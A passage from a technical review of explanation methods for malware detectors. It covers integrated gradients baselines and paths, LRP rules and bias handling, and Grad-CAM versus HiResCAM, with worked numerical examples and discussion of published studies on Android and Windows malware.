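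That second drawback is larger for 0-or-1 features than for most data. *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out that a Boolean input often equals its baseline value, which removes its effect from the explanation, while a continuous input rarely does. The paper suggests coding features as -1 and 1 instead. But a zero baseline then lies halfway between absent and present, which corresponds to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the old coding. The example detector's neuron is off along the whole path from that baseline to the app, so saturation returns and the attributions are (0, 0, -0.15).

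An obvious alternative is the average benign app, but its value for READ_PHONE_STATE is 0.5, which no real app can have. In the table, this baseline makes SEND_SMS look twice as important as READ_PHONE_STATE, although the two are interchangeable, because the value of the rarer permission changes more between the baseline and the app. Expected gradients averages the attributions over several real benign apps, which avoids fractional values in the baseline and treats the two permissions equally. However, it also mixes a baseline that the app clearly outscores with one that it merely equals, so an attribution of 0.25 describes neither comparison. Averaging is the more common remedy in recent work, and *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several versions that differ in how they pick or weight the baselines.

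*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, a 2025 paper on medical data, recommends another option, a counterfactual baseline. This is an input that differs from the case in as few features as possible and gets a neutral prediction. For malware, it would be the same app without the features that move the prediction from neutral to malicious. The attributions become short and readable, but the search for the baseline determines in advance which features can receive any.

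Lu and Thing (2022), in *PhilaeX*, object that the right baseline for integrated gradients is unclear in some fields and that the method does not work for random forests. Their own method, which they tried on Android malware, starts by choosing a set of the app's features that brings the malware probability as close as possible to 50%. This set amounts to a decision-boundary baseline built from features the app has, although Lu and Thing use it to select features rather than as the start of a path.

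How much the choice of baseline matters depends on the model. For an image classifier tested on 500 pictures, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports quality scores for integrated gradients of 0.16 with a black baseline, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the picture, using the same method and model each time. An Android study that reports integrated gradients without naming its baseline omits a choice that could affect its results by a similar amount.

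### Apps with a quarter of a permission

At α = 0.25, the example app's SEND_SMS feature has a value of 0.25. Real apps either request the permission or don't, so the training data contained only zeros and ones and did not determine how the detector behaves in between. Sarpong and Commey likewise say that with zero baselines in general, the early part of the line often runs through off-distribution inputs, where the training data do not constrain the gradients.

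A second detector shows what can go wrong:

f2 = 1 - ReLU(1 - 3·x1 - x2) - 0.3·x3

This detector gives all eight possible apps the same scores as the example detector. On the line from the empty vector to (1,1,1), its neuron receives 1 - 4α and switches off at α = 0.25. SEND_SMS has a slope of 3 for a quarter of the way and gets 0.75, while READ_PHONE_STATE gets 0.25. The attributions are therefore (0.75, 0.25, -0.3) for this detector and (0.5, 0.5, -0.3) for the example detector, although no test on apps could distinguish the two. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, which applies only to functions that agree on every input, because the detectors differ on fractional inputs. That difference doesn't help an analyst who deals only with whole permissions.

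The extra weight that f2 gives SEND_SMS never changes any app's score. One could argue that an attribution should still reflect this weight because f2 does have it, but it is hard to see in what sense the detector relies on it.

A better reply is to change the path so that it switches on one feature at a time. Completeness then applies to each step separately, so each feature's attribution equals the difference between the scores of two whole-number vectors. Fractional values no longer influence the result, and both detectors get the same attributions. However, the attributions depend on the order in which the features are switched on, as with (1, 0, -0.3) and (0, 1, -0.3). Averaging over all orders removes that dependence and gives the Shapley value, which requires far too much computation to calculate exactly for thousands of features.

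Language researchers met this problem early, because no word lies halfway between two others. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line with a nonlinear path whose points lie near real words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) spaces points evenly along the straight line, then moves each to the nearest word, with an adjustment that keeps the path from doubling back. This idea does not transfer to a Drebin vector, because all features that differ from an empty baseline have the same value α at any given point on the line. Rounding turns them all on at once, halfway along, so the only points left on the path are the baseline and the app.

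Niwarthana and colleagues raise the further objection that such methods can still produce a combination of values that never occurs, because they move each coordinate to a valid value separately. Their data are discrete, like Android features, with each of 1,654 genetic variants taking the value 0, 1 or 2. They link every person in the training data to the most similar others, measured by the number of variants in which two people differ, and look for the shortest chain from a healthy person to the patient. The path then runs through real people, in four steps on average, and the attributions still satisfy completeness. The stretches between two people remain artificial, but they are shorter.

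Changing the path made a large difference. The gradient varied almost ten times as much from step to step on the straight line as on the chain, and the two rankings of variants had a correlation of only 0.41. The team also simulated data in which they had planted 30 variants with known effects. With 2,000 people and effects that depended on combinations of variants, the chain recovered the planted variants with a score of 0.57, against 0.31 for the straight line and 0.02 for guessing. When the effects were additive, the scores were 0.62 and 0.61, as expected from the linear case. With 200 people, both methods did poorly (0.19 and 0.11).

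A similar chain of real apps might be possible for Android, and malware families would supply close neighbours. But to keep the attribution of unchanged features at zero, Niwarthana and colleagues allow only intermediate samples that match both ends on those features, and they use the direct line if no such samples connect the ends. Few apps would qualify under Drebin, because its vectors contain component names and web addresses that hardly any other app shares. Interchangeable features may also get unequal attribution, depending on which the chain changes first.

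It is therefore sensible to distrust the exact split of attribution between overlapping features in Drebin-style detectors, though the features' joint total can be more stable. With the empty baseline, SEND_SMS and READ_PHONE_STATE together get 1 point on every path and for both detectors above, because neither permission interacts with LAUNCHER.

### Bytes, opcodes and embeddings

For detectors that take bytes or opcodes as input, the straight line from baseline to input fails at an earlier stage. The size of a byte's value has no useful meaning, so these networks usually begin with an embedding, a table that assigns a learned vector to each possible byte. The table has no entry for a fractional value such as 150.5, so the network has no output there and therefore no gradient.

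The solution is to draw the line between embedding vectors, because the rest of the network accepts any values there. If the embedding table maps each byte to eight numbers, integrated gradients produces eight attributions for each position in the file, and their sum is the byte's attribution. Opcodes work the same way. Summing preserves completeness, so analysts can also add up the attributions within larger units, such as an instruction or a method. *Attribution-Driven Explainable Intrusion Detection with Encoder-Based Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to network traffic. It writes each connection's features as text in a fixed format, so the attributions of the text fragments map back to the features.

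Implementation invariance no longer holds after this move. Two networks can give every file the same score but have different embedding tables, so their attributions can differ. Niwarthana and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to all methods of this type. It is the same problem as in the f2 example, on a larger scale.

The baseline also needs a new definition, because the all-zero vector may not be the embedding of anything. Sundararajan and colleagues still used it for text, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. However, *Beyond Attention*, a 2026 study of a model for gut bacteria, found much larger completeness errors with an all-zero baseline than with one derived from the data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a special mask symbol as the baseline, which appeared constantly in its model's training to mark missing text.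 The paper considers zero vectors and padding off-distribution for ordinary language models, which never learned to treat them as missing information.

### What the method found in MalConv

The best-known use of integrated gradients on malware concerns Windows, not Android. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019) examines MalConv, a network that takes the raw bytes of a Windows program instead of hand-picked features. MalConv pads short files with the value 256, which no real byte can have, and embeds each value as eight numbers. The paper examines a public version that takes up to one megabyte.

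Demetrio and colleagues considered two baselines, a file of zero bytes and an empty file consisting only of padding. They chose the empty file because MalConv gave it a malware probability of almost zero, compared with 20% for the zero bytes. Padding appears in MalConv's training data, much as the mask symbol does in the language model's, but a file of only padding is hardly typical of that data. They then averaged the eight attributions of each byte, which keeps the ranking of the bytes but makes the total an eighth of what completeness requires.

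In a malware sample, many bytes of the file header received large attributions, some towards malware and some towards benign. They included bytes of the DOS header, which predates Windows. Modern systems use only two values in it, a two-letter signature and a pointer to the newer headers, and the rest is much the same in every program. When the team added up the attributions by region, the code section had a large share, but the newer headers, which Windows uses to load the program, outweighed the other sections. The paper's introduction describes MalConv as almost ignoring the code, but the regional totals do not support this.

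Demetrio and colleagues then changed only the DOS header of 60 malicious programs, leaving intact the two values that Windows needs. They chose the new bytes using MalConv's gradient, and MalConv then classified 52 of the programs as benign. The programs still worked as before. This confirms that altering the header can change MalConv's output substantially, but it is weaker evidence that the header produced the original verdicts, because the attack could insert values that normal programs never have there.

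In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), members of the same group, computed integrated gradients for a larger sample of 210 malicious and 210 benign Windows programs. They used the empty file as the baseline and 50 steps, then squared the attributions and measured each region's share of the total for MalConv and a deeper network called BBDNN.

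| Detector and files | Code | Slack bytes | DOS header |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 54% | 26% | 5% |
| MalConv, malicious | 51% | 9% | 7% |
| BBDNN, benign | 48% | 41% | 2% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 55% | 11% | 3% |

Code receives about half of the total in each case, a less extreme result than in 2019. The two studies used different files and added up the attributions differently, so their figures do not contradict each other. Even 7% is a lot for the DOS header, which occupies a tiny part of the file. The result for the slack bytes, unused space that the compiler leaves between sections, is more surprising. A fourth region, data appended to the end of the file, scored exactly zero. But most of the programs were longer than MalConv's one-megabyte limit, and BBDNN's limit is only 100 kilobytes, so the networks often did not receive that data.

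The result for slack bytes also depends on the baseline. Compilers normally fill this space with zeros. If the baseline is an empty file, a zero byte differs from the padding value and can receive an attribution. Demetrio and colleagues had also considered a file of zero bytes as the baseline. That would have given every zero in the slack space an attribution of exactly zero, and the 41% would not have appeared. The same choice arises for Android detectors that turn DEX bytes into grey pixels, because a black image, the usual baseline in computer vision, represents a file full of zeros rather than an empty file.

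## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the classifier's score as a fixed amount and divides it among the neurons of each layer in turn, from the output back to the features. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP needs only one backward pass and no baseline, whereas integrated gradients needs a baseline and a backward pass for each step along the path.

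### Dividing the score

Each neuron j computes a weighted sum of its inputs:

zj = Σ xi·wij + bj

Here xi is the output of neuron i in the layer below, wij is the weight between the two, and bj is a constant called the bias. The term zij = xi·wij is neuron i's contribution. LRP first assigns the whole score to the output neuron as its relevance. It then gives each neuron in the layer below a share in proportion to its contribution:

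R(i←j) = (zij / zj) · Rj

A neuron that feeds several others receives a share from each, and its relevance Ri is the sum of these shares. This step repeats until it reaches the features, whose relevances are the attributions.

Conservation, the guiding principle, requires the relevances in every layer to add up to the score f(x). It resembles completeness, but uses the score itself rather than its difference from a baseline's score. Bach and colleagues warn that conservation alone doesn't make an explanation meaningful. Suppose a linear detector gives SEND_SMS a weight of 2 and LAUNCHER a weight of -1, so an app with both features has a score of 1. A rule that splits the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives SEND_SMS 2/3 and LAUNCHER 1/3. These add up to 1, but LAUNCHER now appears to be evidence of malware.

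The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron without a bias has contributions of 3 and -2.99 and a relevance of 1, its inputs receive 300 and -299. The epsilon rule limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

R(i←j) = zij / (zj + ε·sign(zj)) · Rj

With ε = 0.1, the inputs receive relevance of about 27.3 and -27.2. These values sum to only 0.09, so the stabiliser has absorbed 91% of the relevance. A contribution opposite in sign to zj still receives relevance opposite in sign to Rj.

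The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation by handling positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, it is

R(i←j) = (α · zij⁺/zj⁺ - β · zij⁻/zj⁻) · Rj, with α - β = 1

where zj⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions and zj⁻ the sum of the negative ones. (Bach and colleagues write a plus sign before β and require α + β = 1, so β has the opposite sign in their paper.) Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether. For ReLU neurons it has a theoretical justification: turn down all the supporting inputs together until the neuron is about to switch off, and credit each with its part of the reduction. However, an artefact that lowers the score can then disappear from the explanation, and rules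 of this kind may hardly depend on the network's later layers at all.

Samek and colleagues recommend α = 2 and β = 1 for a wide range of networks because these values give "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", a reason that concerns the heatmaps' plausibility rather than their faithfulness.

### Where the bias goes

In the example detector, the 1 in f = 1 - h - 0.3\*x3 is the output neuron's bias. For the app (1,1,1), the hidden neuron's output h is 0, so the contributions to the output are 1 from the bias, 0 from h and -0.3 from LAUNCHER, for a total of 0.7. With ε close to 0, the epsilon rule gives LAUNCHER (-0.3/0.7) · 0.7 = -0.3 and the bias (1/0.7) · 0.7 = 1.0. The hidden neuron receives zero relevance, so the permissions do too. The attributions are (0, 0, -0.3), which sum to the score only if we add the bias's 1.0.

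This result makes some sense, because the formula starts from a malware verdict and subtracts 1 if the app requests neither permission, so the permissions matter only by preventing the subtraction. But LRP assigns more than the whole score to the bias, which an analyst cannot investigate.

Two obvious methods return this relevance to the features. The first divides each bias equally among the neuron's inputs, as *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) does in a network that classifies texts by topic. The second leaves the bias out of the denominator. *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning* (Warnecke, 2024) writes the epsilon rule this way, which makes conservation exact when ε is 0. The table shows the results of both methods on the example detector, along with those of two versions of the alpha-beta rule that treat the bias as one more contribution.

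| Rule, for the app (1,1,1) | SEND_SMS | READ_PHONE_STATE | LAUNCHER | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, bias keeps its share | 0 | 0 | -0.3 | 1.0 |
| Epsilon, bias divided equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | none |
| Epsilon, bias left out | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | none |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 0 | 0 | -0.7 | 1.4 |

Every row adds up to 0.7, so we cannot use conservation to decide which one to trust. The third row is the worst because it attributes the malware verdict to LAUNCHER alone, although LAUNCHER lowers the score. The second row credits both permissions but gives LAUNCHER the wrong sign, because half of the output bias outweighs its contribution of -0.3. The last row has the right sign but more than doubles the size of the effect. A study that reports LRP attributions therefore needs to state both the rule and the treatment of biases.

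In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) suggest testing the software by setting all of a model's biases to zero and checking that the input relevances sum exactly to the output. Passing this test does not show whether the explanation of the original model, with its biases, is faithful.

### Why the epsilon rule repeats gradient times input

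The first row of the table matches gradient times input for the same app because the two methods give the same result in any network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, provided that ε is negligible and the bias counts as part of zj. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

The proof goes backwards through the layers. Suppose the relevance of neuron j equals its output multiplied by some number Gj, so Rj = xj·Gj. This holds at the output, where the relevance is the score itself and G is 1. The epsilon rule then gives neuron i in the layer below

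R(i←j) = (xi·wij / zj) · xj·Gj = xi · wij · (xj/zj) · Gj

Summing over j gives xi times a new number Gi, so the same pattern holds one layer down. The chain rule computes the gradient in the same way, but with the slope of the activation function in place of LRP's ratio xj/zj. For a ReLU, the two are equal. Both are 1 when zj is positive, because the output then equals zj, and both are 0 when zj is negative.

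In ReLU networks, the epsilon rule does the same calculation as gradient times input, so it also assigns no relevance to saturated features. Agreement between the two methods is therefore not evidence that either is right.

With other activation functions, LRP and gradient times input give different attributions, and LRP's can be better or worse. Take a neuron that applies tanh, an S-shaped function running from -1 to 1, to a sum of 3. Its slope there is only 0.01, but its output divided by its input is 0.33, which is the average slope between 0 and 3. LRP uses this ratio, so it passes relevance through a saturated tanh neuron where gradient times input would pass almost none. The sigmoid function, which runs from 0 to 1, is a problem for LRP because its output is 0.5 when its input is 0. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that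 the epsilon rule fails to give meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoids because a few features receive nearly all the relevance.

The alpha-beta rule differs from gradient times input even in ReLU networks, since it weights contributions by their sign. It can also give different explanations for the same function. We can rewrite the example detector as

f = x1 + x2 - ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) - 0.3\*x3

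which gives the same score for every possible input, including fractional ones. The epsilon rule again gives (0, 0, -0.3). With α = 1 and β = 0, however, the attributions change from (0, 0, 0) to (0.35, 0.35, 0), because the two permissions now contribute directly to the output and no positive bias competes with them. This violates implementation invariance. The second version looks more sensible, but an analyst has no control over which version training produces.

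DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2017, solves the saturation problem by propagating differences from a baseline. As the example detector's input changes from the empty vector to (1,1,1), the sum entering the hidden neuron falls from 1 to -1 and the neuron's output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of these changes is 0.5, so each permission receives 0.5 and LAUNCHER receives -0.3, the same values as integrated gradients gives. DeepLIFT needs one backward pass instead of many, but it again requires choosing a baseline.

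### Tracing byte sequences through a hidden unit

Briguglio and Saad (2020), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Malware Detectors Which Leverage N-gram Analysis*, applied LRP to a network that classifies Windows malware into nine families. The data included no benign files, so the explanations concern what distinguishes one family from another, not what makes a program malicious. The 10,896 files contained more than 2.5 billion distinct six-byte sequences (6-grams). Briguglio and Saad kept 9,980 of these sequences as binary features and fed them to a hidden layer of 40 tanh neurons. They omitted all biases to make the network easier to interpret, which also removes the ambiguity shown in the table above. The network reached a balanced accuracy of 94%.

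For Kelihos_ver3, a family of backdoors, Briguglio and Saad averaged the relevance of each 6-gram over all correctly classified files. Five of the top 15 were also among the top 15 by weight in a separate logistic regression model, which they take as partial validation. The first-ranked sequence is 034C6F61644C in hexadecimal. Its last five bytes spell "LoadL" in ASCII, presumably the start of a function name such as LoadLibrary. Others in the list spell "TlsGe" and "Dispa", so fragments of names received much of the relevance.

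The fragments overlap, which limits how finely we can interpret their ranking. Four of the five shared sequences have identical weights in the logistic regression, to the last printed digit, which suggests that they nearly always occur together. But their average relevances in the network range from 0.08 to 0.12. If the sequences do always occur together, that difference reflects how training happened to distribute the weights rather than which sequence matters more.

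Briguglio and Saad also set the four highest-ranked sequences to zero in every correctly classified Kelihos_ver3 file, and the network still classified all of the files correctly. They conclude that the network is somewhat robust, which is reasonable because overlapping fragments of the same names remained in the input. But the result cannot confirm that LRP found the right features, because zeroing four irrelevant sequences would also have left the classifications unchanged.

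They then used LRP to measure the relevance of each hidden neuron for the Kelihos_ver3 file that the network classified with the highest probability. To do this, they removed the last two layers and ran LRP on the smaller network that remained. Neuron 40 had by far the highest relevance, at 0.61. They used a second small network, containing only the inputs and this neuron, to find which 6-grams contributed most to its activation. The top ten had similar relevances, between 0.026 and 0.034.

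This trace benefits from using LRP instead of gradients. Neuron 40, the most relevant neuron, was extremely saturated, with a tanh output of -0.99997. The slope there is about 2,700 times smaller than the ratio of output to input, so gradient times input would have made the neuron look almost irrelevant.

The trace doesn't identify a behaviour. In one example, Briguglio and Saad locate the sequence D0506A00E8B8 in the disassembled program. It starts with the last byte of an addition, covers two instructions that push values onto the stack, and ends partway through a function call, so an analyst has to read the surrounding code to interpret it.

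### Checking malware tags against behaviour

TagVet, which Pirch, Warnecke and colleagues presented in 2021, uses LRP to check malware tags. Files in large malware collections have short tags, such as a family name, and many of these tags come from automatic tools that can be wrong. TagVet trains a network to predict the tags from what a program does when it runs, then uses LRP to find the behaviour behind each prediction.

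Its network slides filters over a sequence of tokens (system calls and their arguments) and keeps only each filter's strongest response, like the opcode detector of McLaughlin and colleagues. The text classifier from 2016 does the same, and Arras and colleagues applied a winner-take-all rule to it, which assigns all of a filter's relevance to the position where its response was strongest. They then add up the relevances within each token's embedding, as with integrated gradients. The opcode detector has 64 filters covering eight opcodes each, so at most 512 opcodes can receive relevance under this rule, however long the app is. This keeps the explanations short enough to check by hand, as Warnecke did for several Android families.

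According to Warnecke's account, TagVet ran 5,217 Windows malware samples from 71 families in a sandbox, an isolated environment that recorded their system calls and arguments. The network predicted three kinds of tags: family names derived from antivirus labels (94% accuracy), 60 warnings generated by the sandbox (97%), and 30 groups found by clustering the recorded behaviour (92%). For each sample, TagVet takes the ten most relevant tokens, attaches each to its system call, and counts which combinations recur.

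The sandbox warnings are a useful check because their meaning is known. For the warning "attempts to connect to unavailable TCP servers", the recurring pattern was a connection call and its failure result. Removing the 50 most relevant tokens also lowered accuracy by 14% to 22%, depending on the kind of tag.

One of the main features for the family name AutoIt was a window with the title "autoit v3". AutoIt is a scripting language for Windows. The 136 samples with this tag were spread over 15 behavioural clusters, and no cluster held more than 44 of them. Warnecke concludes that the tag probably records the language the malware was written in, not what it does. An analyst who searched the collection for AutoIt expecting similar behaviour would be misled.

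The evidence is indirect, because LRP explains the network that TagVet trained and not the antivirus products that assigned the name, which may never have used the window title. Like the stand-in for the random forest, the network only had to reproduce the labels and could use any features that let it do so. But TagVet needs less from its stand-in, because it only has to establish whether some recorded behaviour accounts for a tag. The scattered clusters support the same conclusion without LRP.

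### Transformers and other networks with products

The original LRP rules cover neurons that apply a function to a sum with one term for each input. They don't specify how to divide relevance between two factors that are multiplied together when both depend on the app. Gated recurrent networks contain such products. They process a sequence step by step and multiply signals by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of a signal gets through. The survey *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) lists LRP among the techniques for recurrent networks, but LRP needs an extra rule for the gates, such as giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

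The same problem arises in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Malware researchers also use them, as in *I-MAD* (2019). A transformer compares every token with every other and uses the softmax function to turn the results into attention weights that sum to 1. Each token's new vector is the sum of the tokens' value vectors, multiplied by these weights. A transformer also rescales its vectors in normalisation layers, where every output depends on all the inputs.

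Researchers have proposed two main solutions. Ali and colleagues (2022) treat the attention weights and the scale of the normalisation as constants, so all relevance flows through the values. This conserves relevance apart from the biases, but a token gets no credit for directing attention to another token. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) gives half of the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values, then continues back through the softmax. Arras and colleagues point out that the softmax step does not conserve relevance. Softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so it behaves as if it had a bias.

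*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that splitting relevance equally between the factors of a product violates implementation invariance. Suppose y = x1·x2·x3 with the values 2, 3 and 4, so y = 24. If the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, x3 receives half of the 24 and the other two share the rest, which gives (6, 6, 12). If it multiplies x2 and x3 first, the result is (12, 6, 6). The product is the same in both cases, and setting any one of the three inputs to zero would reduce y to 0.

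The team also compared both solutions with leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and records the change in the output. On BERT, a language model trained here to classify the sentiment of film reviews, treating attention as constant agreed better with leave-one-out, mainly because of the middle and later layers. But AttnLRP did better on tests that insert or delete many tokens in order of relevance.

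Leave-one-out is a questionable standard for Android detectors, whose features often duplicate one another. For the example detector and the app (1,1,1), it gives (0, 0, -0.3), so a propagation rule could match these scores exactly and still miss both features responsible for the alarm.

Newer methods still differ in how they treat attention. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a recent rule for image transformers, DAVE, that again holds attention constant, while *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) propagates relevance through the softmax and passes it unchanged through normalisation layers. *RelP* (2025) collects rules for each type of transformer layer and uses them to find the parts of a language model responsible for a given behaviour. Arras and colleagues show that both older solutions amount to gradient times input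 with a modified backward pass, which makes them easy to add to existing software. All of these studies concern language or image models, so anyone applying their rules to a transformer trained on Android code would have to test them again.

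## Grad-CAM and image-like representations of apps

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) produces a heatmap of the input regions that supported a convolutional network's classification. It traces the score back only to a late layer of the network, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation traces it back to the input features. Grad-CAM comes from computer vision, and malware researchers mostly apply it to networks that take an app as an image.

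A convolutional network slides small filters over its input. Each filter responds strongly wherever the input matches the pattern it has learned, and its responses at all positions form a feature map. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps, so later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns. Most networks also shrink the maps along the way. One or more fully connected layers then turn the maps from the last convolutional layer into a score for each class.

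### From feature maps to a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the heatmap for a class in five steps:

1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and run the input through the network to obtain that layer's feature maps A1 to AK.
2. Compute the gradient of the class's score y, before its conversion to a probability, with respect to every position (i,j) of every map.
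3. Average the gradient over all Z positions of each map. The average is the map's weight: αk = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Ak(i,j).
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the maps and set negative totals to zero: heatmap = ReLU(Σ αk·Ak).
5. Enlarge the heatmap to the size of the input by interpolation.

They prefer the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to meaningful parts of an image and its maps preserve positions, which the fully connected layers discard. But these maps have low resolution. In one of their networks they measure 14 by 14, so for an image of 224 by 224 pixels each position covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Its value usually depends on a larger patch of the image, and Grad-CAM doesn't identify which pixels in that patch produced it. Enlarging the heatmap in step 5 makes it smoother without adding detail. A Grad-CAM heatmap therefore marks regions of a late layer,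 not input features, and its values need not add up to the score.

Step 4 discards negative values because, in a photograph, they are likely to belong to other objects. In a malware detector, negative values are evidence that the app is benign, so the heatmap would not show an artefact that lowers the score, like LAUNCHER in the example detector. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the sign of the gradient to mark the regions that count against a class. An analyst looking for artefacts would need both heatmaps.

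To check faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and measured how much the score changed. Grad-CAM's heatmaps had a rank correlation of 0.254 with these changes, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a modified form of the plain gradient. The researchers conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods. It may be, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, so a region's brightness was a poor guide to how much covering it changed the score.

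### What the averaging hides

Step 3 gives every position in a map the same weight, which can misrepresent what individual positions contribute. For example, suppose a map has four positions with values A = (1,1,0,0), and the gradient of the malware score with respect to the map is (2,-1,0,0). If only one fully connected layer follows, position 1 adds 2 to the score and position 2 subtracts 1, so the map contributes 2·1 - 1·1 = 1.

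| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 2 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 2 | -1 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is (2 - 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25, so Grad-CAM marks positions 1 and 2 equally, although position 2 counted against the verdict. Empty positions can also distort the result. If the gradient at positions 3 and 4 were -1, the score would stay the same because the feature map is zero at those positions, but the average would fall to -0.25 and step 4 would erase the whole heatmap.

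In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) remove the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each map by its gradient at each position, then adds up the maps. This is gradient times input, applied to a late layer instead of the features. If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the rest of the calculation is linear, and the HiResCAM values add up to the score minus the bias. Draelos and Carin prove that in this case HiResCAM marks exactly the locations that raise the class score. They offer no such guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, where a neuron can saturate as in the example detector. A "location" is still a position in the last feature maps, with the same uncertainty about which pixels produced it.

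*Grad-CAM++* (2017) builds the weights from the positive gradients only. This is meant to locate objects better, especially when a picture contains several of the same kind. In the example, it would ignore the -1 but still multiply the whole map by one weight, so positions 1 and 2 would again get equal values.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree whenever the gradient is the same at every position of a map. This happens in networks that apply global average pooling right after the last convolutional layer, as many standard image networks such as ResNets and DenseNets do. Pooling reduces each map to its average, and the score depends on the map only through that average. Every position therefore has the same influence, and averaging the gradient changes nothing.

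The opcode detector of McLaughlin and colleagues keeps each filter's strongest response instead of the average, so only that response has a nonzero gradient. Grad-CAM would still highlight every stretch of code where the filter responded, including those that had no effect on the score. HiResCAM would highlight only the stretch with the strongest response.

A less faithful heatmap can look better to people. Draelos and Carin trained a network without global pooling on photographs and had 42 crowd workers compare 250 pairs of heatmaps. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's heatmaps to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object than HiResCAM's. Because the network had only one fully connected layer, HiResCAM's attribution to the last feature maps was exact, so the extra area in Grad-CAM's heatmaps came from averaging the gradients. On chest scans, Grad-CAM's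 heatmaps suggested that a network had based two lung findings on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM's highlighted the lungs.

### What happens to an app in a picture

Daoudi and colleagues objected that filling a rectangle with a file's bytes row by row makes neighbours of bytes that are far apart in the file. The width of the rows determines which ones. Byte 1,000 lies below byte 744 in rows of 256 pixels and below byte 776 in rows of 224. Neither width reflects anything in the app. Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, a study of mostly Windows malware, add that line breaks separate bytes that are adjacent in the file, because the end of one row and the start of the next lie at opposite edges of the image. Some researchers therefore arrange the bytes along a Hilbert curve, a winding path that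 keeps nearby bytes closer together.

Because of the layout, an analyst also cannot treat a single bright spot in the heatmap as a continuous piece of code. Suppose an image has rows of 224 pixels, one byte per pixel, and the network's last feature maps measure 7 by 7. Each position of the heatmap then covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which corresponds to 32 separate 32-byte fragments of the file. These fragments are spread over nearly 7,000 bytes, about 85% of which lie outside the square.

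People can often recognise what a heatmap highlights in a photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and the heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. But an analyst cannot interpret a grey patch in a malware image until someone traces it back to the code.

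### Heatmaps of Android malware

Iadarola, Martinelli and Mercaldo (2021), in *Towards an interpretable deep learning model for mobile malware detection*, turned 8,446 apps into images and used a network to classify each as trusted or as a member of one of six malware families. Its accuracy was 0.96 to 0.97. When a network has several classes, a heatmap explains why an app resembles one family more than the others, which is narrower than explaining why it looks malicious.

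In the magazine ERCIM News, Iadarola, Martinelli and Mercaldo show how an analyst might read heatmaps from a closely related model. They compare a FakeInstaller sample with an Airpush sample. Both images have a similar grey area in the lower middle, which they suggest is characteristic of FakeInstaller. The Airpush heatmap instead highlights the top of the image, so they infer that the top distinguishes Airpush. They propose using such maps to decide whether to trust a prediction.

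The comparison is informative because the heatmaps differ where the images look alike. But it covers only two samples, and the article reports no test of whether altering the highlighted area changes the prediction. If the image starts with the first bytes of a DEX file, its top shows the header and the index of names, not instructions. The network might then have recognised Airpush by the names in its code, which malware authors can easily change.

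The article does not trace the highlighted areas to the source code, leaving that for future work. *A Semi-Automated Explainability-Driven Approach for Malware Analysis through Deep Learning* (Iadarola and Martinelli, 2021), from the same group, uses the heatmaps to point analysts to potentially malicious classes (units of program code). Its network reached an accuracy of 0.944 on 8,430 malicious apps.

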